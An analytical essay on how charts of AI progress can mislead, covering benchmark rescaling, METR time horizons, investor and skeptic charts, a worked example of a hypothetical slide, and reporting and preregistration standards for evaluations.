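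The report's percentages for Chatbot Arena have a different problem. In March 2026, the top US model had a rating of 1,503 and the top Chinese model had 1,464, which Stanford HAI calls a lead of 2.7%. But only the differences between Elo-style ratings are meaningful. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would cut the lead to 1.6% without changing any predicted win rates. A lead of 39 points means that the US model should win about 56% of votes against the Chinese one. Readers can interpret that figure, and it still supports the report's view that the gap is small.

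One of the report's headline findings seems to be a misreading of its own chart. The report gives "error rates up to 42%" for widely used benchmarks, with the highest rate on GSM8K, a school mathematics test. But the chart's vertical axis is labeled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that were in fact faulty. The report also says the method behind the chart reaches up to 84% precision, and 42 out of 50 is 84%. So the researchers probably confirmed 42 faulty questions among the 50 they most suspected, which is a much smaller problem than errors in 42% of the whole test.

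Banks reuse these charts. In December 2025, the American arm of the Japanese bank MUFG published a slide titled *Select AI index technical performance benchmarks vs. human performance*, which shows the previous year's version of the rescaled chart, with human performance at 100%. The bank claims that AI advances "have accelerated in the post-COVID period" and that AI has surpassed people on a wide range of critical benchmarks.

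The claim about human performance is fair if one accepts the baselines, but the chart is poor evidence of an acceleration. Its labels include 94% for English language understanding, 36% for MMLU and 8% for competition mathematics, which are apparently the first points on those lines. A line that starts at 8% has much more room to rise before it reaches the ceiling than one that starts at 94%. The mathematics benchmark dates from 2021 and MMLU from 2020, so the lines with the most room to rise are in the later period. To show an acceleration, MUFG would need a measure that covers both periods and hadn't reached its ceiling in the first. The slide also understates AI performance because its data end in 2024. According to Stanford HAI, by the end of 2025 models had reached or approached the human baseline on several harder tests, including one of PhD-level science.

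More than one way of rescaling is defensible. Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* sets human performance to zero and the first AI result on each benchmark to −100. This removes the head start that guessing gives on MMLU, but exaggerates progress on benchmarks where the first AI result was already close to human performance. English language understanding and competition mathematics would both start at −100, so closing the last 6% of the gap to human performance in English would look as big as closing 92% of it in mathematics.

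### Anthropic's prospectus

BOND tells its readers that its data come from third parties "that use methodologies they deem to be effective". A company that sells shares to the American public can't pass on responsibility so easily. It has to file a registration statement, and the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue over material misstatements and omissions in it. Omissions matter most here because a selective chart can be accurate in everything it shows.

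A company can be liable for numbers that nobody has checked in advance. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, carries the standard notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not judged its accuracy or adequacy. The cover also includes a warning that the preliminary prospectus is incomplete and may change.

Analysts who drew charts from the filing mostly drew financial ones. *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) plots revenue and margins, and *AI* (Parekh, 2026) plots quarterly revenue against the cost of computing and notes that the filing has 94 pages of risks. Capability matters to the business plan. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the plan is for AI to improve AI, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it can't achieve this. Investors can learn from the plan what the company needs its models to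 do, but the plan doesn't measure their current abilities.

Financial figures leave room for selection too, even when they are audited or carry legal liability:

| Measure | Figures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First-half revenue | $1.16 billion in 2025, $16.3 billion in 2026 | Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* |
| Growth in quarterly revenue | About 144% in the second quarter, 47% in the third | Sacra's *Anthropic* |
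| Estimated annualized revenue | $65 billion in July, $80 billion in October | Sacra |
| First-half net loss | $80.7 billion | Rijo |
| First-half cash flow | $3.9 billion coming in | Mowshowitz |

A chart of Anthropic's first-half revenue shows 14-fold growth in a year, while a chart of its quarterly growth shows a sharp slowdown. The company's loss, which looks catastrophic, includes a $72.4 billion non-cash charge. Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic had to revalue some of its notes because its shares had become more valuable, which increased the loss.

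The slowdown also makes future revenue hard to predict from the filing. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculates that the next year's revenue would be about $82 billion if the third quarter's slowdown continued, and $193 billion if revenue grew at the slowest of eight rates measured from the filing.

Neither curve is a good guide to how fast Anthropic's models are improving. METR found that the models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, but revenue growth fell by two thirds within that period. Mowshowitz attributes the weak third quarter partly to customers' dislike of some of Anthropic's models, a policy on data retention and strong competition from OpenAI's Astra.

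### What demand can show

Despite these problems, investor reports are useful. BOND put data from universities, research groups, companies and government agencies in one place, and named its sources so readers could check them. It also included unflattering charts, such as one with estimates that a leading American AI company took in $3.7 billion in 2024 and spent $5 billion on computing. BOND wrote that the economics of general-purpose models "look like commodity businesses with venture-scale burn". Its optimism about capability has also held up well. On Humanity's Last Exam, one of the harder tests missing from the MMLU slide, the best models gained 30 percentage points in one year, according to Stanford HAI.

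Demand also provides evidence that benchmarks can't. Customers try a model on their own work, which no benchmark designer selected, and they notice if it is slow, unreliable or hard to use. If they keep paying for it, it is probably useful for something. Azhar reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models at most six months old, which suggests that customers care about improvements and move to better models quickly. But some of this switching may be automatic. If a company makes its newest model the default, many customers will switch without comparing it with the old one.

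Revenue also depends on a model's price, its marketing and the difficulty of switching, as well as its quality. In an analyst note on Anthropic, PitchBook (2026) cites Claude Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Pro, 69.2% to 58.6%, but argues that the company's real protection is its programming tool, Claude Code, because customers have built it into their systems. PitchBook expects benchmark leads to halve in six to twelve months and the difficulty of switching to last. Anthropic's lead on that benchmark had instead grown to almost 16 points by July, according to OpenAI's own table. Even so, if customers stay because leaving is difficult, as PitchBook argues, sales can keep rising for some time after a rival has built a better model, which would make revenue an unreliable measure of capability.

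## How skeptics choose their charts

Skeptics of AI progress face the same choices as laboratories and investors, but usually make them in the opposite direction. A company that wants to show progress needs a benchmark on which scores can still rise. Someone who wants to show a slowdown can pick one where scores are already near the maximum, or one so hard that every model fails it. They can also end the chart at a disappointing launch or require a higher success rate. Many of the resulting charts are accurate, and some include information that launch charts leave out.

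### Tests that are nearly finished or barely started

In August 2025, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was about 75%. The LessWrong user Aaron Staley pointed out that this was well below the trend in *AI 2027*, which required 85% by the end of the month. The record had been about 64% when the scenario came out in April, so it had risen about 11 points instead of 21. This is a fair check on the forecast, because the forecasters had chosen the benchmark and the number themselves. It is weaker evidence that AI in general was slowing down, because the benchmark's unreliable grading, which later led OpenAI to retire it, was bound to make scores level off even if models kept improving.

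A very hard test instead gives a flat line at the bottom of the chart. The forum post *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* argues that the choice of tasks matters a great deal. Its example is ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that ARC Prize released in March 2025. A chart of OpenAI's GPT models on these puzzles "would mostly just be a flat line".

That was accurate, but it is expected of a new benchmark. Designers look for tasks that current models fail, so older models also score near zero, even if their abilities differ widely. On the S-shaped curve from earlier, a model whose ability rises from −6 to −3 in steps of one scores 0.2%, 0.7%, 1.8% and 4.7%, which looks flat on an axis that runs to 100%. Three more steps take it to 50%. On the next test in the series, ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's score went from 7.8% to 99.9% in two months of 2026, although the company had changed some settings.

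The post adds that even a score of 100% wouldn't show that a system has general intelligence. This is consistent, since a test can rule out general intelligence without proving it. But the post's title is about 2030, and a failure in 2025 is evidence about that year's models.

### Charts that end at GPT-5

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, after promoting it heavily. Two days later, in *GPT-5*, Marcus (2025) called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". The Decoder reports that he also called it "the latest incremental advance", barely better than the previous month's model. In *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport judged it marginally better than earlier models in some uses and worse in others. Wilkins wrote in *Scientists Are Getting Seriously Worried That We’ve Already Hit Peak AI* that progress was "slowing down to a crawl".

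A model can be barely better than last month's and still be on a steep trend, so the size of its improvement depends on which earlier model it is compared with. On METR's chart, GPT-5's time horizon was 25% longer than that of Grok 4, the leader from July. If horizons double every seven months, they grow by about 10% a month. At Greenblatt's estimate for 2025, a doubling every 135 days, they grow by about 17%. The 25% gain was slightly above both trends, though METR's estimates are too noisy to tell these figures apart. GPT-5's horizon was 34 times as long as that of GPT-4, which came out 29 months earlier.

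Claude Opus 4.6, released six months after GPT-5, had a time horizon about five times as long. Nobody could have known that in August 2025, but the skeptics could have looked at the longer trend, as Greenblatt did that month.

Greenblatt's post also supports part of Marcus's case. Greenblatt had thought there were reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. But several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's and a large expansion of reinforcement learning had not produced a very large jump. GPT-5 was therefore good evidence against the fastest forecasts, though it did little to show that progress had plateaued.

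Newport also argued, in a *New Yorker* article that Marcus quotes with satisfaction in *OpenAI's Waterloo?*, that the training companies do after a model's initial training wasn't strengthening models as much as scaling once had. He compared it to improving a Toyota Camry: "no amount of tweaking will turn it into a Ferrari". The index figures are evidence against this. Much of what distinguishes reasoning models is this later training, and Epoch AI finds that its capability index has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since the first of them appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

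The same figures fit Marcus's narrower claim better. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (February 2025) argued that pure scaling had failed to produce artificial general intelligence after investments on the order of half a trillion dollars. If the fast progress came from reasoning rather than size alone, he may be right about pure scaling even while AI improves quickly. Readers should assess these two claims separately, because a chart can support one without supporting the other.

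### Raising the success threshold

In 2026, Claude Mythos's point on METR's chart alarmed many people. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that there were no data at 95% or 99%. He is right that many jobs need higher reliability than that, and METR's staff agree.

A higher success threshold mainly moves the line down and doesn't necessarily make it less steep. GPT-5's 80% horizon, 25 minutes, was about two and a half doublings below its 50% horizon. If later models' success rates fall with task length in the same way, the 80% line runs parallel to the 50% line and reaches each level only 10 months later if horizons double every four months, or 17 months later if they double every seven.

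The trend lines for the 50% and 80% horizons may not be parallel. From o3 to GPT-5, the 50% horizon grew by 49% and the 80% horizon by only 25%. Both figures are noisy, and one pair of models can't show whether the trends differ, but it is still useful for skeptics to ask for the 80% line.

In the same discussion as Staley's comment, the user β-redex made good use of the higher threshold. They noted that *AI 2027*'s superexponential curve reached four hours at the end of 2025, and couldn't see how any model that year would have eight times GPT-5's horizon. By December, the best 50% horizon was about 2.6 times GPT-5's.

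Marcus also argued, in discussing Mythos, that much of the recent advance probably came from tools, such as code interpreters and programs that check answers, rather than from larger models. The source of the advance makes no difference to a customer, but it matters to someone betting that making models bigger will be enough to keep improving them.

The other was that Mythos was not far off the trend on Epoch AI's index, a broader measure than METR's tasks. That too depends on the models in the comparison. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had an AI redraw METR's chart of Anthropic's progress several times: without trend lines, with public models only, and with only the largest models of each period. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fitted the data quite well. This is smaller than METR's headline figure of about twice the earlier rate, but still an acceleration.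 dprkay posted the original chart next to the new ones, which few people on either side of the argument do, so readers could see the effect of each choice.

Marcus has also criticised predictions from METR's chart in general. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* quotes him and the computer scientist Ernest Davis as calling such attempts "misguided". In 2026 the predictions did go wrong, but by underestimating progress, which Marcus wouldn't have expected. Cotra, for example, soon thought her forecast was much too low.

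### Naam's comparison with real work

The most substantial skeptical charts of 2026 use new data. In September, Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who foresaw the fall in solar power prices, explained why he doubts that AI will soon improve itself explosively (*Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, 2026). On November 21, his *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared forecasts based on benchmarks with what OpenAI and Google had measured among their own employees.

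Naam estimated the benchmark side indirectly. He took models' scores on Epoch AI's capability index and converted them to METR time horizons at 80% success. He then divided these by the 80% horizons from the companies' internal work:

| Benchmark or forecast | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Index estimate for the same model | 33 | 41 |
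| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Index estimate for the frontier on September 1 | 133 | 177 |

Dividing the frontier estimate of 26.7 hours by 133 and 177 gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. If the first row was calculated from the same internal figures, the benchmark estimates for the companies' own models are between 6 and 7 hours.

The first and last rows measure different things. When both sides of the ratio use the same model, it shows how much longer that model's horizon is on benchmarks than in real work. When one side uses the projected frontier, the ratio also includes the distance between the frontier and the company's own model. For OpenAI, 133 is about 33 multiplied by 4, and only the 33 relates to real work. Someone who wanted a dramatic headline could write that benchmarks overstate AI 177-fold, but 33-fold is a more defensible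 figure from the same data.

Naam published both comparisons, so readers can see the difference. The frontier figure is useful because forecasters usually extrapolate the frontier, but testing their forecasts properly would require the frontier model's record on real work.

### How OpenAI measured its own agents

Unlike METR, which gives every model the same tasks, OpenAI studied whatever its researchers happened to ask for. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) explains that the company used an AI agent to classify its researchers' sessions with coding agents and identify tasks with a known outcome. OpenAI grouped these tasks by how long a person would have needed. It excluded uncertain outcomes and any chart point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. In more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, a person intervened at least once.

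In November, OpenAI published figures for success without help, using an updated method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the rates in the first two rows below. The last two rows come from drawing METR's kind of curve through them, with each group of tasks placed at its middle on a log scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours):

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
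|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Fitted horizon at 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Fitted horizon at 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The fitted 80% horizon for October is close to the 12 minutes behind Naam's ratios and is consistent with his claim that this horizon has grown far more slowly than the forecasts. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, in line with several trends that METR and others have estimated. The same four percentages can therefore support a chart of rapid progress or one of near-stagnation.

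The 50% figure for October is more reliable because it falls within the range of the data, while the 80% figure extends the curve to tasks a tenth as long. If the October rate for the longer tasks were 33% or 37% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 or 10 minutes, respectively, but the 50% horizon would still be between 2.1 and 2.3 hours. OpenAI has data on shorter tasks that would make the 80% estimate more precise.

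OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and four fifths of their tasks are easy. Their overall success rate is 68%. They then improve to 90% and 40%, so researchers give them harder work, and half their tasks are now hard. The overall rate falls to 65% even though the agents got better at both kinds of task. Grouping tasks by length removes only some of this effect, because a four-hour task can be routine or difficult. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, and at 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models.

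Google's data are more limited. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI has automated some parts of the company's AI research but has not significantly accelerated it from end to end, and that people remain involved. This is broadly consistent with Naam's argument, but it is not a measurement of task length.

### Three objections

In an addendum, Naam responds to three objections: that the index might be the wrong measure, that Anthropic might be far ahead of the companies he studied, and that some of the tasks might have been impossible.

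The index adds uncertainty because each point may not correspond to the same percentage increase in hours, especially beyond the task lengths METR has measured well. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally* compares the index to IQ, because modelling assumptions determine what one point means. But ordinary errors in the index are too small to explain the 33-fold gap. If the index rises 14 points a year and horizons double every four months, one doubling equals about 4.7 points. The 90% interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro is about that wide, so an error of that size would change the hours by a factor of two. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or almost 24 points.

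A comparison without the index is also possible. According to news reports of METR's November update, GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week. If that means 40 hours at 50% success, it is roughly 18 times the fitted 2.2 hours from OpenAI's researchers. Changing the threshold and dropping the index cuts the ratio by almost half, but the gap is still large.

The second objection, about Anthropic, is hard to test because the company hasn't published comparable data and has redacted most of METR's best evidence. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress. An Anthropic lead could explain why the projected frontier is so far above OpenAI's real work, which would account for part of the 133. It can't explain the 33 or the 41, because each company's model is on both sides of those comparisons.

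Outsiders have one small experiment with Anthropic's models. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make the same training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That is a considerable gain in usefulness between models released four months apart. But METR calls the experiment a pilot, and a script's speed is easy to measure, so the result doesn't show how Anthropic's models do on messier work.

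The objection about impossible tasks is the best of the three, because it matters most at high thresholds. Researchers may ask for things that nobody could do, such as fixing a problem caused by missing data. If 10% of tasks are like this, an agent has to succeed at 89% of the possible tasks to succeed at 80% of all tasks. On GPT-5's curve, that would cut the 80% horizon from 25 minutes to about 11, but the 50% horizon only from 137 minutes to about 104. If 20% of tasks were impossible, no agent or person could have an 80% horizon longer than zero. Neither Naam's comparison nor OpenAI's success rates include a human baseline.

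The human times may also differ. If OpenAI's estimates assume an employee who knows the code, rather than a newcomer like METR's testers, its tasks will seem shorter than METR's at the same difficulty. Several explanations together could account for most of the factor of 33, since three that each contribute a factor of about three would multiply to about 27.

### Real work and automatic scoring

The gap matters even if much of it comes from measurement. Benchmark charts don't show how models perform on work that people want done, and OpenAI's data are some of the first large-scale evidence of this. Newsroom America notes that people disagree about how to interpret the gap, which is reasonable, but that disagreement doesn't justify ignoring it.

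An earlier experiment, reported in METR's *Research Update* (2025), suggests one cause. Researchers gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks had taken the projects' own programmers 1.3 hours on average. The model's code passed the programmers' tests 38% of the time (±19 points), close to the rate expected from its time horizon of about an hour. But when the researchers reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand, none was good enough to add to the project without changes. Even those that passed every test would have needed an estimated 26 minutes of repairs, mostly because of missing tests, poor documentation and untidy code.

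When scored automatically, the real tasks were about as hard as METR's benchmark had suggested. Most of the gap appeared when people judged the same work as a whole. The study is small and covers an old model on two demanding projects, and zero out of 15 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%. It still shows how a benchmark can accurately measure the part of the work it scores but mislead readers about the rest.

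The gap may not be permanent. The researchers saw the model make partial progress on documentation and tests, and thought these skills might be improving as fast as the others from a lower starting point. OpenAI's figures fit this, since unassisted success on the longer tasks rose from 13% to 35% in seven months. Naam's 80% horizons suggest that reliability is improving more slowly. Both can be true, and a good chart of real work would have a line for each success threshold.

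### How charts of inability age

Low scores on hard benchmarks have been a poor guide to scores the following year. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 83%, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The best score in the original Humanity's Last Exam paper, from early 2025, was 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools.

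The test settings changed between the early and later scores. FrontierMath got a larger token budget and corrected problems, and the early scores on Humanity's Last Exam came from models without tools. These changes make the exact size of the gains unreliable, but they are unlikely to account for most of a rise from 5% to 97.6%. A 2025 claim about what AI couldn't do, based on either benchmark, would have been right at the time but badly wrong within two years.

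Anyone who answers skeptics with these two benchmarks is also choosing which evidence to show. Both benchmarks consist of questions with answers that a grader can check, the kind of task on which models have improved fastest, and both are well known partly because scores on them rose so much. Progress looks slower on the task of designing new AI evaluations, where METR's rating of the best models moved only from below the bar to borderline above it in a year. But these grades are so coarse that a model could improve a good deal without moving up.

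A skeptic could also use OpenAI's September data to plot high-level planning as a share of the text its coding agents produced. The line would be accurate and nearly flat. The share was still tiny in August 2026, even though researchers were using agents far more for every kind of work than in January. But OpenAI's researchers still set the priorities themselves, so the line may show what they choose to delegate rather than what the agents can do.

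## Checking one chart from start to finish

A full check of a progress chart can take hours, mostly spent searching for settings and scores that the chart maker left out. Many charts don't need a full check, because a reader can sometimes reject the title's claim without looking up any scores. The list below starts with questions a reader can answer with little more than the chart and its notes, and ends with the two long searches. A reader can stop as soon as an answer rules out the claim.

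1. What exactly is the claim? Write it as one sentence with a quantity, a period and a kind of task. If the title is too vague for that, rely only on the numbers printed on the chart.
2. What result would have counted against it? Look for a score or slope that would have made the chart maker drop the title. If the notes don't give one, choose your own before going on. If no result could have counted against the claim, the chart is no evidence for it.
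3. What does the benchmark measure? Look for the kind of task, the scoring rule and the highest score a perfect model could get. If you can't find them, limit the claim to "scores on this test".
4. What does the axis show? Look for its unit, its starting value and whether it is linear or logarithmic. If it has no numbers, ignore the shape of the line and use only the printed scores.
5. Why does the chart begin and end where it does? Move each end by one point and see whether the claim survives. If there is no reason for the dates, the claim holds only for the period shown.
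6. How large is the error? Look for error bars, or for the number of tasks, which is enough for a rough estimate. If you find neither, disregard gaps of a few points.
7. What do the reference lines stand for? For a human baseline, look for who took the test and under what conditions. If the notes don't explain a line, disregard any claim about crossing it.
8. How much of the line is a projection? Find the last measured point and the reason for the shape of the line beyond it. If there is no reason, treat the forecast as one guess among several.
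9. Did all the models take the test under the same settings? Look for the model versions, attempts, tools and computing budgets. If they are missing, assume that they could explain a small lead, and perhaps a large one.
10. Which results are missing? Compare the chart with the same author's previous one, with rivals' charts and with independent tests. If you find nothing to compare it with, don't assume that the results shown are typical.

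### An invented slide

Suppose an investor presents a slide titled "AI will automate coding in seven months". It shows the best score on a benchmark of 100 coding tasks: 15% at month 0, 35% at month 6, 60% at month 12 and 75% at month 18. A straight line runs through the points and continues to 100%, which the investor has labelled "full automation". The notes give only the benchmark's name.

The title claims that the score will reach 100% about seven months after the last point, and that coding will then be automated. The second claim fails at question 3. A model with a perfect score can do these 100 tasks, but programmers also decide what to build and maintain it for years, which the benchmark doesn't test. A reader who only wants to know whether programmers will lose their jobs can stop here.

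It would count against the first claim if a second curve fit the scores equally well but stayed clearly below 100% on the same date. The axis is fine, since it runs from 0% to 100% in equal steps. The choice of dates matters more. All four scores together give a slope of 3.4 points a month. The last two alone give 2.5 points a month and put 100% ten months away, while the middle two give 4.2 points a month and put it six months away.

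With 100 tasks, the usual formula for sampling error gives each score a margin of 7 to 10 points either way. The table compares the scores with two fitted lines, the investor's and one that is straight on the log-odds scale and so flattens as it approaches 100%.

| Month | Score | 95% interval | Straight line | Log-odds line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 8–22% | 16% | 16% |
| 6 | 35% | 26–44% | 36% | 33% |
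| 12 | 60% | 50–70% | 57% | 57% |
| 18 | 75% | 67–83% | 77% | 77% |
| 25 | | | 101% | 91% |
| 30 | | | 118% | 96% |

Both lines pass within 4 points of every score, so the data can't show which is better. But when the straight line reaches 100%, the log-odds line is at about 91%. The log-odds line passes 99% only at month 39 and never reaches 100%. Even if it has the right shape, sampling error alone could move its 91% forecast to anywhere from about 84% to 95%. If the straight line has the right shape, it could reach 100% about three months earlier or later.

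Like the interval for the accounting test, these intervals reflect uncertainty about how the models would do on other tasks of the same kind. The models' results on these particular 100 tasks are less uncertain. NIST's *New Report* warns that common ways of analysing benchmarks may confuse different notions of performance, such as these two, or misjudge the uncertainty.

The missing settings could matter more than the noise. If the model at month 18 had two attempts at each task and the others had one, its single-attempt score could be as low as 50%, which is below the score at month 12. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science does allow evaluators to adapt the prompts and settings to each model if they want to know the most it can do, but it recommends always scoring answers in the same way. The investor should state whether the chart compares models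 under identical settings or each model at its best. The investor may also have looked at several coding benchmarks and picked the one with the steepest rise, so a reader should look up two or three others.

An honest version of the slide would be titled "Best scores on a 100-task coding benchmark over 18 months". It would show four dots with error bars on the same axis, and no line for full automation. The notes would list the models, their test settings and any other coding benchmarks the investor had checked. If the investor wanted a forecast, the slide could extend both lines as dashes to month 25, with a label noting that the data fit either one.

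From these data, the investor can conclude at most that the best reported score on this benchmark of 100 coding tasks rose from 15% to 75% in 18 months, a gain of 60 points, give or take 11. If the settings turn out to match, the investor can add that models became much better at tasks of this kind.

### How to weigh the answers

A fault rules out a claim if correcting the fault could plausibly remove the result. The same fault may rule out only some claims, so it helps to list the claims that someone might base on the slide. The margins below are calculated as if the errors in the four scores were independent.

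| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Scores rose over 18 months | Gain of 60 points, ±11 | Stands, unless the settings changed drastically |
| The latest model beats the one before | Gain of 15 points, ±13 | Weak, because the settings are missing |
| Progress is slowing | Last gain 10 points smaller than the one before, ±23 | Unsupported |
| The score will reach 100% at month 25 | Another line that fits equally well gives 91% | Unsupported |
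| Coding will then be automated | The benchmark doesn't test most of the job | Fails |

A claim usually fails if it depends on a wrong number or if the benchmark doesn't measure what the title is about. Missing error bars, a cut axis with readable labels or an unexplained human baseline usually only weaken it. Smaller faults can add up if they all push the result in the same direction. For example, a favourable benchmark, an extra attempt and a lucky run might each add 4 points to a model's score, which together could give it a 12-point lead over an equally good rival.

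Finding a fault in a chart doesn't establish the opposite claim. It leaves readers with whatever evidence they had before they saw the chart. Showing that the investor's straight line is unjustified doesn't show that AI coding is reaching a plateau, since the apparent slowdown is well within the noise. Some faults also hide progress. If the newest model had a smaller computing budget than the others, a fair test would have shown a larger gain.

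### What two reporting standards ask for

Readers could answer most of these questions in minutes if chart makers published the details. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes 28 criteria for the reports that AI companies publish about new models. The criteria are meant for benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, but many would suit any benchmark.

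A report used to support a claim about a trend should state how many tasks the model attempted, which version of the model was tested, and what prompts, tools and resource limits it had. It should also give the number of runs, a margin of error and any results under other conditions. If there is a human baseline, the report should state who took part and how much time they had.

Companies should also state what evidence would have changed their conclusions, whether they registered this in advance, and how they expect performance to change over the next three to six months. If a company made such predictions in every report, readers could check how reliable its earlier ones had been. STREAM rates only the reporting, so a company can get full marks for a clear description of a poor test.

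*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathers published results into a common record and flags what is missing, with the aim of not giving companies another form to fill in. The record covers whether someone else could rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether scores from different setups or organizations agree. It also traces each score to the exact version of the benchmark. For example, one GPT-5 score on "MATH" comes from a version called MATH-500. A chart maker who missed that might connect scores from two different tests as if they were from the same one.

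The collection had about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, it lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairs of a model and a benchmark, so readers had no second score to compare it with. Both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported results for 180 pairs. The outside evaluators' entries for these included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' included none.

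These figures may understate disclosure. The collection depends on automatic conversion, leaderboards and volunteer contributions, so it may lack a setting that a company published in a separate document. A reader who starts from the chart would still have to find that document.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 STREAM criteria they assessed, 16 were met at least partly by one or more reports, and no report met the other seven. No report fully described how the company got the best performance from its model, or specified what results would have changed its conclusions. On any single benchmark, the Gemini report fully or partly met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria.

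All three reports came out before STREAM, so the companies weren't ignoring it. The researchers had helped write the standard they applied, but they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. They chose reports that were detailed for their time, so other companies' reports may have been worse.

One of their examples shows how a test's format can hide progress. OpenAI reported that o1 and o3 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one answer per question. The test's creators later recommended a harder format in which the model has to find every correct answer. In that format, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. A chart of OpenAI's scores would miss this 9-point gain.

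### Naming the benchmarks in advance

A company can fully describe its results on five benchmarks without mentioning that it ran fifteen others. Carro, Burnell and colleagues write in *PREP-Eval* that recent reports from some of the largest developers contain very little information about why the companies chose their benchmarks or whether they ran others.

One recommendation is preregistration, a practice from medicine and psychology in which researchers file a time-stamped plan before they collect data. For a progress chart, the plan could name the benchmarks, the test settings, the rule for including models and the type of trend line. It could also state what result would count against the claim. Readers would then notice if a benchmark in the plan was missing from the chart.

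*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much freedom researchers have without such a plan. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether an irrelevant number sways a language model's estimates. Depending on the version, the effect was strongly positive, absent or strongly negative. Vaccaro considers ordinary benchmarking less vulnerable because the questions and scoring rules are fixed. That is true of a single benchmark, but a chart maker who can choose among dozens of benchmarks still has much of that freedom.

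Preregistration is easy to fake when the models are already available, because a researcher can run the test first and register it afterwards. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest registering the test before the next suitable model comes out, then running it on that model. They tried this on two tasks known to have no real effect, using 11 combinations of prompts and settings. When a combination produced a false effect on one model, the effect did not appear on the next model in 73.9% of cases for one task and 72.7% for the other.

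An independent forecaster could use the same method by naming the benchmarks and settings before the next launch. The same deadline would constrain a developer less, because the developer can test its own model for months before anyone else sees it. A developer would therefore have to register its plan before those tests began, or let outsiders choose the benchmarks.

Even a registered plan needs checking. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, registered the yearly trend it would report and lists its departures from the plan. But the paper says only that the plan was registered before the preprint was published. Registration before the data were collected would be stronger evidence against selection.

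*Reproducibility* (2025) recommends preregistration on the whole, but notes that it can cause researchers more stress and make projects take longer. Carro and colleagues consider their full protocol unsuitable for evaluations on very short deadlines, which may rule it out for many launches. But a company could publish a bare list of benchmarks in a few minutes.

A list can also go out of date if a benchmark becomes saturated or turns out to have faulty answers between registration and launch. The company could still report the score, explain the problem and add a newer benchmark, marked as a later choice. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* describes a more flexible two-stage plan. Researchers fix the metrics and baselines before training a model, and the remaining details before seeing the test data. A chart maker could similarly name the benchmarks first and use practice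 tasks to settle the prompts later.

A harder problem is that publicly committing to certain benchmarks gives a company more reason to train its models for them. Keeping the test questions private would help, and so would letting an outside group pick some of the benchmarks after training ends.

For launch charts, a modest version of preregistration seems worthwhile. A company could list every benchmark it ran on its last model, promise to report the same ones for the next, and explain any it drops. It could still add new tests, and readers could tell whether a missing benchmark had been retired or left out to hide a bad score. Few evaluators seem to have publicly made even this kind of commitment. In Reuel and colleagues' records, the field for a preregistration link is empty for all 635 benchmarks, although the records are new and may have missed some.
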